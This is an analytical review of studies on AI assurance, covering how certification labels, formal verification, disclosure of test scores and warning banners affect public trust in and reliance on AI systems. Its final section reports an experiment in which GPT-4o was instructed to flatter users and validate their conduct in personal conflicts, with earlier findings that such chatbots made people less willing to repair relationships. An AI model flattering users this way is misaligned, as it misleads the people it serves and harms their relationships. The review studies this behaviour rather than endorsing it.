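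None of the participants had heard of "AI assurance". They quickly grasped the idea by comparing it with car safety tests, school inspections and bank regulation. They assumed that familiar products had already passed some kind of check, and had little interest in the details. In everyday life they relied on shortcuts such as a well-known brand, a friend's recommendation, a professional-looking website or a certification mark.

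This assumption limits what a company can gain by announcing a test. A customer who already believes that a phone's face recognition has passed safety checks learns little from hearing that it has. News that the company had skipped the checks would surprise the customer more and could reduce trust.

The researchers also tried out particular terms and judged how reassuring people found them:

| Reassurance | Terms | Typical reactions |
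|---|---|---|
| High | safety testing, validation, risk assessment, legally compliant | Clear and official, or directly about a danger |
| Medium | performance testing, impact assessment, audit | Familiar, but unclear who checks, what they check or who benefits |
| Low | formal verification, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment | Jargon, or hard to imagine in practice |

"Performance testing" made some participants think of a company improving its product for its own benefit. "Conformity assessment" is the EU AI Act's name for the procedure that high-risk systems must go through, but participants wanted to know what the system was supposed to conform to.

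The ranking only roughly reflects how participants felt about the words themselves. They liked "validation" partly because the explanation they received mentioned an independent check. They discussed "formal verification" for self-driving cars and "bias audit" for lesson planning, so their feelings about each use may have affected their view of the term. The sample of 35 people is also too small to show how common any reaction is in the country.

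Fairness was a particular difficulty. Most participants were unaware that an AI system could be biased, apart from some from ethnic minorities and some who were confident about how AI works. Others doubted that people with their own prejudices could check a machine for prejudice. The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed spent much of their time on bias, so a company could do valuable auditing that reassured few of its customers.

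Participants cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise and did not trust developers to assess their own products, because developers profit from a favourable result. For health care, they preferred bodies they already knew, such as the National Health Service or the British Medical Association. Some saw a clear role for the government in certification, while others questioned its competence. The phrase "trusted third party" did not help, because people could not tell whether it meant an independent body or another business.

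Certification was popular because it saved people from having to investigate for themselves. Participants mentioned the British Lion mark on eggs and the Financial Conduct Authority's mark on financial products, although they were not sure how the authority evaluates firms. For most, knowing that an AI product was certified was enough to build trust. However, people who do not ask what a mark requires will trust it just as readily when the certifier's standards are lax.

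The effect of assurance also depended on the stakes. Participants were willing to unlock a phone with their face without any information about tests. Self-driving cars seemed far more dangerous, and while safety tests reassured some people, others would consider riding in a self-driving car only after wide public use had proved the cars safe. Assurance may therefore have its greatest effect between these extremes, where people are worried enough to want a check but not so worried that they dismiss it.

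### Support for a rule and trust in the result

Support for safety rules and trust in AI are different attitudes. A person can support compulsory testing because she distrusts AI companies, and still distrust them after they pass. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 30% of those who wanted the government to maintain safety rules trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted development to go as fast as possible.

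Stronger distrust does not always bring stronger demand for tests. In Gallup's figures, trust in businesses fell most among young adults, yet in Verasight's poll 47% of adults under 30 strongly supported disclosure of test results, compared with 63% of those aged 65 and over. Some young people may think that published results would make little difference.

Quinnipiac's March poll came closer to measuring the effect of proof. Quinnipiac asked Americans to imagine that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, who worked on the poll, took this as a sign of distrust. Wanting both is also sensible if the human sometimes catches errors that the AI misses, and 84% would accept some use of AI in reading their scans. But Quinnipiac did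 not ask a comparison group about a tool without such proof, so the poll cannot show how many people the proof persuaded.

Some surveys ask people directly whether assurance would change their minds. In an earlier study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2023, three-quarters of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurance mechanisms in place, from monitoring to certification. This is the closest that polls come to supporting the claim that testing raises trust, but respondents were predicting their own reactions, and they were thinking about assurance because a researcher had just mentioned it. The British focus groups had the same problem. Participants asked for more detail about tests only after a long discussion, and some already used products such as Alexa without that detail. Experiments that show a label to some people and not to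 others do not rely on such predictions.

Pollsters could learn more from real rules by interviewing the same people before and after a rule takes effect, in places with and without it. California's law on reports for frontier models would have been a good opportunity, though pollsters would have to ask Californians whether they had heard of the law. Developers also publish their reports for everyone, including people in other states, so the comparison between states would be imperfect.

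## Experiments on labels and certificates

In the standard experiment on certificates, participants read a short description of an AI system. For a randomly chosen group, the description includes a certification label. Participants then rate how much they trust the system and how willing they are to use it. If the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the label or from any text shown with it.

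In one variant, the same people rate the system twice, first without the label and then with it. This takes fewer participants because their first ratings serve as the comparison, but they can easily guess what the researchers expect to find.

### One experiment from start to finish

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults who had heard of AI but did not work with it. A market research agency recruited a sample that matched the country's population in age and gender, and paid each person three francs for the 15-minute survey.

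Participants first chose two imaginary AI systems, one from a group with high stakes for the user (medical diagnosis, job applications or loans) and one from a group with lower stakes (music recommendations, route planning or pricing a used car). Those who chose job applications imagined applying to a company that uses a program called MyJob. They would upload a CV and personal details such as their address and marital status, and MyJob would decide whether to invite them to an interview. Participants then rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("absolutely").

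Next, participants read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss mark owned by a non-profit foundation, the Swiss Digital Initiative. To get it, a company must pass an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants rated how important these four subjects were and answered questions about labels in general. Finally, they rated their two systems again, this time assuming both had received the label.

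| Average rating (0–100) | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues emphasise that the label had a larger effect when the stakes were high, but the low-stakes ratings also had less room to rise. Before seeing the label, participants were on average 51 points short of complete trust in the high-stakes system and 33 points short in the low-stakes one. The label closed 18% of the high-stakes gap and 20% of the low-stakes gap, so the stakes may have made little difference to its effect.

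A more serious problem is that participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. Between the two sets of ratings, they were asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI system's decision, and 71% said yes. Those who said yes would have looked inconsistent if they then left their ratings unchanged. No comparison group rated the systems twice without a label, so it is impossible to tell how much of the nine-point rise came from the survey's questions.

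Some of the extra trust was probably also unjustified. The label does not cover accuracy, yet it raised the typical rating for every system, including the one that makes medical diagnoses. Storing patients' records securely is no evidence that the diagnoses are correct. Some of the 12 people interviewed before the survey warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

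The Swiss Digital Initiative contributed 2,500 francs towards the sample. It had an obvious interest in the result, though the researchers report that they designed and analysed the study independently.

### Separate groups and a longer label

Random assignment removes the problem of participants comparing their own before-and-after ratings. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) used it in three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes*. For the first two, they borrowed the MyJob scenario and recruited people through social media and direct messages. Most of these participants lived in Germany, and their average age was about 28. In the first experiment, 128 people read about MyJob with or without a simple label. In the second, 232 people saw no label, the simple label, or a longer one listing the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group set in 2019.

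For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 846 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nearly all lived in Britain, and recruitment followed quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Some participants read about systems that decide on job or university applications, and others read about systems that recommend music or television series. This experiment used the longer label.

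All three experiments used seven-point scales. They measured trust in the system's competence with statements such as "MyJob is competent", and trust in its goodwill and integrity with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". The table gives the difference between the groups with and without a label.

| Experiment and label | Trust in competence | Trust in goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
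|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second, simple label | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second, label with criteria | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third, label with criteria | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

In a direct comparison, the label that listed its criteria raised trust in competence by 0.55 points more than the shorter label, and trust in goodwill and integrity by 0.41 points more. The researchers suggest that people can judge a system better when they know what the label stands for. But the longer label may simply have looked more impressive, since the experiment did not test whether participants understood the criteria. In the Swiss interviews, only two of 12 people said that the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected.

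The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The first two experiments both tested a simple label, using the same scenario and recruitment method, yet the label's effect on trust in competence was more than twice as large in the second. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers do not explain it. They also did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

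In the third experiment, the label also worked about equally well for high and low stakes. This fits the idea that the difference in the Swiss study came mostly from the limited room at the top of the scale.

De Almeida and colleagues conclude that a label makes people more willing to use a system by increasing their trust in it. Their statistics are consistent with this, because the label had no significant effect on intention to use the system once they controlled for trust. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the label, and participants rated trust and intention in the same sitting. Participants who saw the label, decided that MyJob was worth using and then described it as trustworthy would have produced the same pattern.

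### What a label does to systems without one

Participants in the third experiment rated two systems. One group saw a label on only one of them, while the comparison group saw no label on either. The first group rated the unlabelled system's competence at 3.92 out of seven, compared with 4.21 in the comparison group. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. Their trust in its goodwill and integrity was lower too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

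The label widened the gap in perceived competence between the two systems by about 1.08 points, of which 0.79 came from higher trust in the labelled system and 0.29 from lower trust in the unlabelled one. O'Neill's standard is that people should trust only what deserves it, so a wider gap is good if the unlabelled system is worse, but unfair if its developer is equally careful and cannot afford an audit or is still waiting for one. The paper warns that slow or biased certification would make this problem worse.

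The wording of the experiment probably contributed to the loss. Every participant read that some AI systems have a certification label, and each description of an unlabelled system stated that it had not received one. This made the comparison fairer, because both groups knew that such labels exist. But products in shops are not normally marked as uncertified, so customers have to notice that a label is missing and decide what that means.

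When people have not heard of a label, its absence does not seem to worry them. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) asked 102 people to rate an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant, first without a label and then with a low, intermediate and high rating for data security and privacy. Trust rose with the level on the label, and participants would pay a higher premium when two products' levels were further apart. Products without a label got about the same trust as products with an intermediate one.

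Pfeuffer's participants treated unlabelled products as average. According to the earlier theory of disclosure, this rewards vendors who hide bad results. But the participants were not being naive, because they rated those products before they knew the label existed. Participants in the British experiment knew that a label existed, and they trusted the unlabelled system less. Together, the studies suggest that a voluntary label puts pressure on vendors of poor products only once the public has learned to look for it.

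Unlike a simple certificate, Pfeuffer's label can lower trust in a bad product because it has levels. When a certificate is missing, customers cannot tell whether the product failed its audit or was never audited. However, a company with a low grade will not want to display it unless a law or a large customer requires it to.

### A seal that had no general effect

In a preregistered online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect people's trust. Trust did rise, however, among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

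That exception could explain much of the disagreement with the other studies. Suppose a seal raises trust by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale among people who trust its issuer and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.64 points if 80% of participants trust the issuer, but 0.16 if only 20% do. With ratings as spread out as those in the British experiment, researchers would need about 55 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect, but nearly 900 for the smaller one. Two good studies with different issuers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether seals work.

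This explanation still needs a direct test, because participants' trust in institutions predates the experiment. Those who trust a certifier may be more trusting in general, and so more likely to believe whatever a researcher tells them about an AI system. To separate the effect of trust in the certifier from that of general trust, an experiment would have to randomly assign participants a credible or dubious certifier.

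How researchers explain a label probably matters as well. De Almeida and colleagues told people who saw a label that a specialised foundation had awarded it, that a panel of experts had checked the system, and that the criteria came from the European Commission's expert group. Their experiments therefore tested a label together with a short argument for believing it. A seal that people must interpret themselves might well achieve less. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues most wanted a seal to verify the AI system, but verification seals were the kind they understood least.

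Differences between samples explain some of the variation in the size of the effect, but not the disagreement over whether labels work at all. Measured as a share of the full scale, the label raised trust by 7% to 9% in the Swiss study and by 13% to 16% in the British one, both of which used quotas to resemble the population. In the second social media experiment, it raised trust by 26% to 44%. Young, educated people who answer a researcher's message may be more comfortable with AI than most, and perhaps more eager to help. But the first social media experiment found effects close to those in Britain, so the method of recruitment cannot fully explain the larger effects in the second.

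Explicitly stating that a system was uncertified may have increased the effect in the British experiment, but it does not fully explain the results either, because the largest effects came from an experiment that did not mention certification to people who saw no label.

Another possibility is that labels do little for systems that people already trust or firmly distrust. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, report that Wischnewski's team interpreted its result this way, suggesting that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems. In the Swiss figures, ratings that were already high did rise less, but the figures don't support the claim about distrusted systems. Willingness to use the hiring system rose from 36 to 64 out of 100, while willingness to use the car-pricing system rose from 75 to 80. However, only 66 people had chosen the hiring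 system, and a rating of 36 is not outright rejection.

### Who should award the certificate

If a label's credibility comes from its issuer, companies and governments need to know which issuers people accept. In the Swiss survey, which asked this as an open question, 49% of participants named government, 37% named a non-governmental organisation, and only 5% named a company.

The preference was weaker in an experiment by the marketing researchers Blösser and Weihrauch, described in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*. They chose Britain as a difficult case because trust in government was low there, and recruited a representative sample of 404 people. Participants watched a short film about AI and then read about eight uses of it, such as allocating social housing, predicting crime, examining medical scans and setting insurance prices. Each person heard about only one kind of certifier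 and rated how much they approved of it for each use, from one to seven.

Average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial auditor and 4.17 for a company declaring its own compliance. The government's lead over the auditor and the company was statistically significant, but its lead over the non-governmental organisation was not. The lead was clear for health and public safety, where British public bodies already handle most regulation, and absent for finance and social services.

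Self-declaration did as well as an outside auditor, which is surprising because participants in the British focus groups did not trust developers to assess their own products. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that people did not fully understand the difference. The study's design may have made the difference harder to see, because someone who hears only about self-declaration has nothing to compare it with. The preference for non-profit bodies over profit-making ones was clearer in a pilot study, where each of the 302 participants judged every kind of certifier. A customer who sees a single label on a website is in much the same position as the participants in the main study, and may not ask who awarded it.

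The experiment measured approval of the certifier, not trust in the AI system. A person could think the government is the right body to certify predictive policing and still object to predictive policing.

Interviews suggest some reasons for these preferences. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a company's summary of a 2026 academic study, describes interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups wanted independent certifiers and valued transparency, but the lay users viewed certification more positively. They were content with a yearly check, while the experts wanted one after each update.

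Under annual checks, a model that passes in January and receives a major update in February could keep its certificate for another 11 months. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two audits during that time. If lay people think of certification as being like a car's yearly inspection, they may trust an old certificate more than they should.

Fischer and colleagues showed 16 AI practitioners a label, modelled on the EU's energy label, that graded AI models on performance and resource use. The practitioners' trust depended heavily on the credibility of the body behind the label, which one of them called "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". They were divided, however, over whether developers could certify themselves.

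### What the certificate covers

Some certificates cover an AI system itself, and others, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, cover how a company manages its AI. In an experiment reported in *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024), users found a certificate for the application more trustworthy for high-risk uses than one for the development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, the management certificate seemed to work best.

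Participants could make this distinction because the researchers had described what each certificate covered. A small logo on a product may not make that coverage clear.

People also judge a company on things other than its certificates. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) studied this with vignettes, short descriptions that vary several features at once. The vignettes described imaginary AI companies by five features, each with three possible levels, which gave 243 different companies. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each graded 40 of these companies on trust. The researchers treated each person's first 13 grades as practice and analysed the other 27, a total of 16,200. The table shows how much the grade rose, on average, between the worst and best level of each feature.

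| Worst level | Best level | Rise in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Does not explain how its AI works | Explains it fully | 1.82 |
| Does not foresee its technology's benefits for society or use customers' feedback | Does both | 1.52 |
| Follows its own internal standards | Follows international industry standards | 0.62 |
| AI copes with standard environments | AI also copes with a variety of complex ones | 0.14 |
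| Uses a small amount of public data | Uses a small amount of data designed for the task | 0.02 (not significant) |

Full explanations raised trust about three times as much as outside standards did. National standards raised trust by 0.47, nearly as much as international ones. The descriptions did not indicate that ordinary people would understand the explanations, so Prissé and colleagues conclude that simply explaining the technology in public inspires confidence. This conclusion would worry O'Neill, who warned that publishing information does little for people who cannot assess it.

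The study does not show that people would rather have an explanation than a certificate. The researchers left certification out of the descriptions because experts had told them the concept still lacked practical meaning. A company that "adheres to" a standard may never have been checked by anyone. The gaps between levels also differ. The worst level for explanations, "provides no explanations", sounds like a refusal, whereas the worst level for reliability, an AI system that performs its tasks in standard environments, sounds adequate. If the worst level for reliability had been a system that often gives dangerous answers, reliability would probably have mattered far more.

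### Imaginary products and untested intentions

All the experiments that measured trust in an AI system with and without a label used descriptions, and the Swiss, British and German ones used invented products. Inventing a product such as MyJob ensures that participants have no earlier opinion of it, but it also removes most of the information that people normally use, such as brands and friends' recommendations. A label may add little to someone's trust in a company they have dealt with for ten years, but more to their trust in an unknown one.

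Most of the labels had no history either. The label that de Almeida and colleagues designed had never appeared on a product that later failed, and no newspaper had accused its issuer of being too close to the companies it certified. Real marks can acquire a bad record. Scharowski and colleagues mention the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets European rules, and which some have put on products that do not.

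The systems were also imaginary and untested, so there was no fact about whether they deserved their labels. The experiments can show that a label changes trust, but not that it makes trust more accurate. Pfeuffer's study comes closest because trust followed the grade on the label, but this shows only that people believed the grade. If a lax certifier had given every product the top grade, people would presumably have trusted them all.

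Participants' answers also had no consequences for them. It is easy to agree with "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future" when no job is at stake. The statement is an odd measure of choice, because the employer decides whether to use MyJob and the applicant has to accept it. The premiums in Pfeuffer's study were hypothetical too. Studies in which people used a system, spent money or learned about its published flaws are a better guide to reliance.

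Finally, participants saw the label once, usually with an explanation beside it, and rated it within minutes. Outside an experiment, people see a label many times and rarely read about it. They may learn to recognise and trust it, or stop noticing it, especially if many other labels compete with it. One of the Swiss interviewees said there were already about 20 labels for organic food and that consumers could hardly tell them apart.

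## Experiments on trust after use and on choice between systems

In the label experiments, people rated products they had never used, mostly without having to choose between them. Real customers soon see how well a product works, and many have several to choose from. Researchers have recently begun to study people in that position and to measure what they do with an AI system as well as what they say about it.

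### When a certified system makes mistakes

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes a 2026 paper by Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer on an online study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Some used a certified system and others an uncertified one, and reliability also varied. OwnYourAI sells consulting on AI governance and its figures are second-hand, so they warrant more caution than figures from the paper itself.

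Before using the system, people rated their trust in the certified version at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 for the uncertified one. On a five-point scale, that difference would be about 8.5% of the range, close to the effect in the Swiss label experiment. The result differs from the 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which seals generally had no effect on trust. The certificate also lowered vigilance, people's readiness to watch for errors, from 3.87 to 3.67. Lower vigilance saves effort when a system is reliable, but participants did not yet know whether theirs was reliable.

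The certificate had raised people's trust before they could tell a good system from a bad one. After they had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. Experience had made their trust better calibrated, because it now depended on how well the system worked.

The certificate still affected trust indirectly. When a certified system performed badly, it violated people's expectations more than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment reduced their trust. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where two of the paper's authors work, says that certificates raise users' expectations beyond what certification can guarantee.

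OwnYourAI describes the result as a sharper decline in trust, but that does not mean people ended up trusting the certified system less than the uncertified one. If trust in both fell to 2.6, the certified system would have lost 0.93 points and the uncertified one 0.59, because the certified one started higher. A vendor of an unreliable product might therefore still gain from a certificate, at least until customers have used the product.

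Performance also mattered most in an experiment on human advisers, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026). Errors lowered people's trust and their intention to use the service again. It made no reliable difference whether the adviser worked alone, consulted an AI system or had one check the work automatically.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

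Trust ratings do not measure whether people relied on the bacteria system at the right moments. Researchers often study this by asking participants for an answer, showing them the AI's advice and letting them answer again. A participant should keep her first answer if it was right and the AI was wrong, and switch if it was wrong and the AI was right. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of the latter cases in which people switch.

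According to OwnYourAI, the certificate increased relative AI reliance, especially when the system was unreliable. People with a certified but faulty system were more willing to accept its advice when it was correct. The company presents this as more appropriate reliance, which is surprising because the certificate had also made people less vigilant.

However, the measure covers only half of appropriate reliance. Suppose an unreliable AI disagrees with a user's first answer on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 40 of them. If she switches to the AI's answer half the time, regardless of which answer is right, she gets 50 questions right, 20 by switching and 30 by keeping her own answer. A certificate then leads her to switch 70% of the time. Her relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 70%, but she gets only 46 right, 28 by switching and 18 by keeping her own answer. She would have done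 best to ignore the AI, which would have given her 60 correct answers.

If the certificate had made her switch more often only when the AI was right, her total would have risen to 58. Researchers also need to know how often people rejected wrong advice to distinguish these possibilities, and OwnYourAI reports no improvement in that. The finding is therefore weak evidence that certificates help people judge advice, but it does suggest that a certificate can affect what people do even after it stops affecting their stated trust.

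### A mathematical proof that hardly moved investors

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested a much stronger form of assurance than an ordinary certificate. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a particular property for every possible input. For an automated financial adviser, the property might be:

for every client *x*, if *x* is risk-averse, then the recommended portfolio *f*(*x*) is low-risk.

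A program called a solver searches for a counterexample, in this case a risk-averse client who would get a risky portfolio. If it shows that none exists, the property holds even for clients with unusual combinations of preferences that no tester would think to try.

In the experiment, 520 participants in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank, leaving the rest in an account where it would lose value to inflation. One group got an AI adviser called FinBot and no information about its quality. A second group read that the TÜV, a German organisation well known for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot, and a third read that FinBot had been mathematically proven to work correctly. The fourth group got a certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

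| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the inheritance as €10,000. Neither the certificate nor the proof had a statistically significant effect on trust in FinBot or on the amount invested. Trust was slightly lower with assurance than without it.

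The paper's title raises the question of whether verification might be "decisive for investment behavior", and its discussion emphasises the €15,000 difference in medians, suggesting that a seal might influence behaviour without people noticing. That reading puts too much weight on the medians. Participants tended to choose round numbers, so a few people moving from €50,000 to €80,000 can shift a median a long way. The proven FinBot also had the largest share of people who invested nothing, at 7.5%. The difference in averages was only about €4,300, and given how widely the answers varied, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a €3,000 decrease and a €12,000 increase in the amount invested. Verification may still have a useful effect on investment, but the study provides little evidence of one.

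Participants may have had good reasons to ignore the assurance. The description of the certified FinBot stated that certification did not ensure it functioned correctly, and that of the proven one stated that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. Few labels include such caveats. De Almeida and colleagues gave people reasons to believe their label and found clear increases in stated trust. The proof also concerned whether FinBot would respect a client's preferences, not whether it would make money, so an investor who understood this might sensibly invest no more than before.

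Other participants may not have understood what formal verification was. Few people know, and the experiment did not explain it at length. Tausch and colleagues use a model from *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), in which evidence of quality affects people's judgment of a system only if they notice it and know how to use it. Participants did report a clearer idea of how FinBot worked when it was formally verified (3.30 out of five) than when they knew nothing about its quality (2.95). But the experiment did not test their understanding, and people who feel they understand a system may be overconfident.

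Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers, such as a bank's software purchasers, might make better use of a proof than end users do. This seems likely, because a bank can hire someone to check what the proof covers.

### Trust won by luck

In the last part of the experiment, the scenario moved ahead five years. Half the participants learned that their adviser had earned 10% a year, and the others that it had lost 3% a year. At those rates, an investment of €55,000 would have grown to about €89,000 or shrunk to about €47,000. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after success than after failure, a very large difference for a psychological experiment. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.91 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.42.

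The descriptions listed the market as one reason for the result. Market movements can produce losses under a good adviser or gains under a reckless one, so a single return is much weaker evidence of an adviser's quality than participants seem to have assumed. In the bacteria study, people who saw many errors had reason to distrust the system, but people who trusted the adviser here after a gain may only have been rewarding it for good luck. Most customers also cannot learn of a rare fault from their own experience, though a proof or a large test might reveal it.

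Tausch and colleagues had expected certified and proven advisers to lose more trust after a failure, because disappointed customers would feel misled. They found no clear pattern. This does not contradict the bacteria study, because in this experiment the assurance had not raised trust in FinBot in the first place.

The inheritance was imaginary, so participants had no real money at stake. Their stated trust and their behaviour were related but far from identical. Trust explained about a quarter of the variation in how much they invested, and the rest came from other factors, such as attitudes to risk or a preference for round numbers.

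### A laboratory market with bad systems

A customer comparing several systems needs to know which one to trust more. To study this, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a market for lemons with 330 participants. Each participant made 30 yes-or-no decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth ten pence.

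Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. The list of systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

The researchers also varied what participants could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they saw each system's accuracy in an earlier test, either about 65% or about 90%. All the good systems had the high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, which were less accurate in use than in the test because their training data were weak. With full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of the training data and could identify the good systems with certainty.

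The partial label resembles a published benchmark result, which is informative but can flatter a system that works badly outside the test. The experiment's settings determine how much it could help:

| Poor systems out of ten | Chance of a correct answer from a system chosen at random | Chance from a system chosen among those with the high score |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 67.5% | 81% |
| Six | 45% | 65% |
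| Nine | 22.5% | 34% |

With six poor systems, for example, four good systems and two poor ones have the high score. Someone who picks one of these six high-scoring systems gets a good one two-thirds of the time, and so gets a correct answer in 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 15% = 65% of cases.

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. A person of that ability should always delegate when three systems are poor, whether or not she sees the scores. When six are poor, she should delegate only if she can see the scores. When nine are poor, she should decide for herself even if she can see them, because most of the systems with high scores are still poor.

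### Better choices without more delegation

The scores helped people avoid poor systems. The odds that a delegated decision went to a poor system fell by about 90% when three systems were poor, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were. Participants who saw the scores earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions in the market with three poor systems, and 24 more in the market with six. That is roughly one extra correct answer in ten. With nine poor systems, the gain in earnings was too small to distinguish from chance.

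But participants did not delegate significantly more often when they could see the scores. Across the groups that saw scores and those that saw only names, participants delegated about 60% of decisions with three poor systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, using AI too little with three poor systems and too much with nine.

This is the clearest example in these experiments of the difference between raising trust and calibrating it. The disclosure rule made users better off and moved business from poor systems to good ones, which is necessary for careful sellers to survive, according to Akerlof's theory. It also came close to O'Neill's standard, because participants became more selective about what they relied on. But it had no significant effect on how much people used AI, so a government that judged it by usage might have scrapped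 it.

The result counts against the simplest version of the official argument, in which better information about AI leads to more adoption. Information might still lead a company to start using AI if it helped the company identify a trustworthy supplier, whereas Erlei and colleagues paid participants to consider using AI in every round.

Buyers in this market also had better information than buyers in most markets. The scores were honest, vendors could not report them selectively, and participants knew how often a poor system would score high. Sellers could not change their prices, improve their products or leave the market, so the experiment does not show whether disclosure would have led anyone to test more. A system that is wrong on 85% of yes-or-no questions is also far worse than guessing, while real products with hidden faults are usually good enough to keep their customers for a while.

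### Declining a system that is right nine times in ten

Thirty participants had full disclosure in the worst market, where only one system in ten was good. They could see which system was good and avoided the others, but they still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, or about 17 decisions out of 30.

If participants had delegated every decision, they could have expected 27 correct answers and 810 coins. On average they earned 147 fewer coins, the equivalent of about five correct answers. Their 17 delegated decisions would have produced about 15.6 correct answers, which leaves roughly 6.5 from the 13 or so they made themselves. They were therefore right about 51% of the time on their own, little better than chance, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

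In the same market, full disclosure increased delegation by about 25 percentage points, from about a third of decisions to 58%. The ideal increase was 100 points, because people should have delegated no decisions without disclosure and all of them with it.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Another, less troubling possibility is that some people found the hotel reviews interesting and were happy to give up about 49 pence, the value of five correct answers, to judge some for themselves.

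The choice was also all or nothing, since participants could not see the AI's answer before deciding whether to accept it. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll about medical scans wanted both a human and an AI, an option this experiment did not offer. With that option, participants might have used the good system more.

Even with these reservations, the result casts some doubt on the claim that testing will lead people to rely on AI. These participants had better evidence than any certificate provides. They knew the system was good and could see how badly they were doing without it, but they still made more than 40% of the decisions themselves.

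### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

If a test finds a fault, a company can warn its users instead of fixing the product. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied whether such a warning protects people from a chatbot that flatters them. Legislators have considered such labels, especially for children.

The 2,610 participants each talked with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives, such as a dispute over having excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable. In earlier experiments, flattering chatbots had made people less willing to repair their relationships.

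One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also said that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. With a difference of 0.18, if one person were picked at random from those who saw the warning and one from those who saw none, the person who saw none would trust the chatbot more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warnings also made people slightly less likely to say they would return to the chatbot.

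Neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. A warned user might therefore form a slightly lower and more accurate opinion of the chatbot without discounting its advice, and still believe that she owed nobody an apology.

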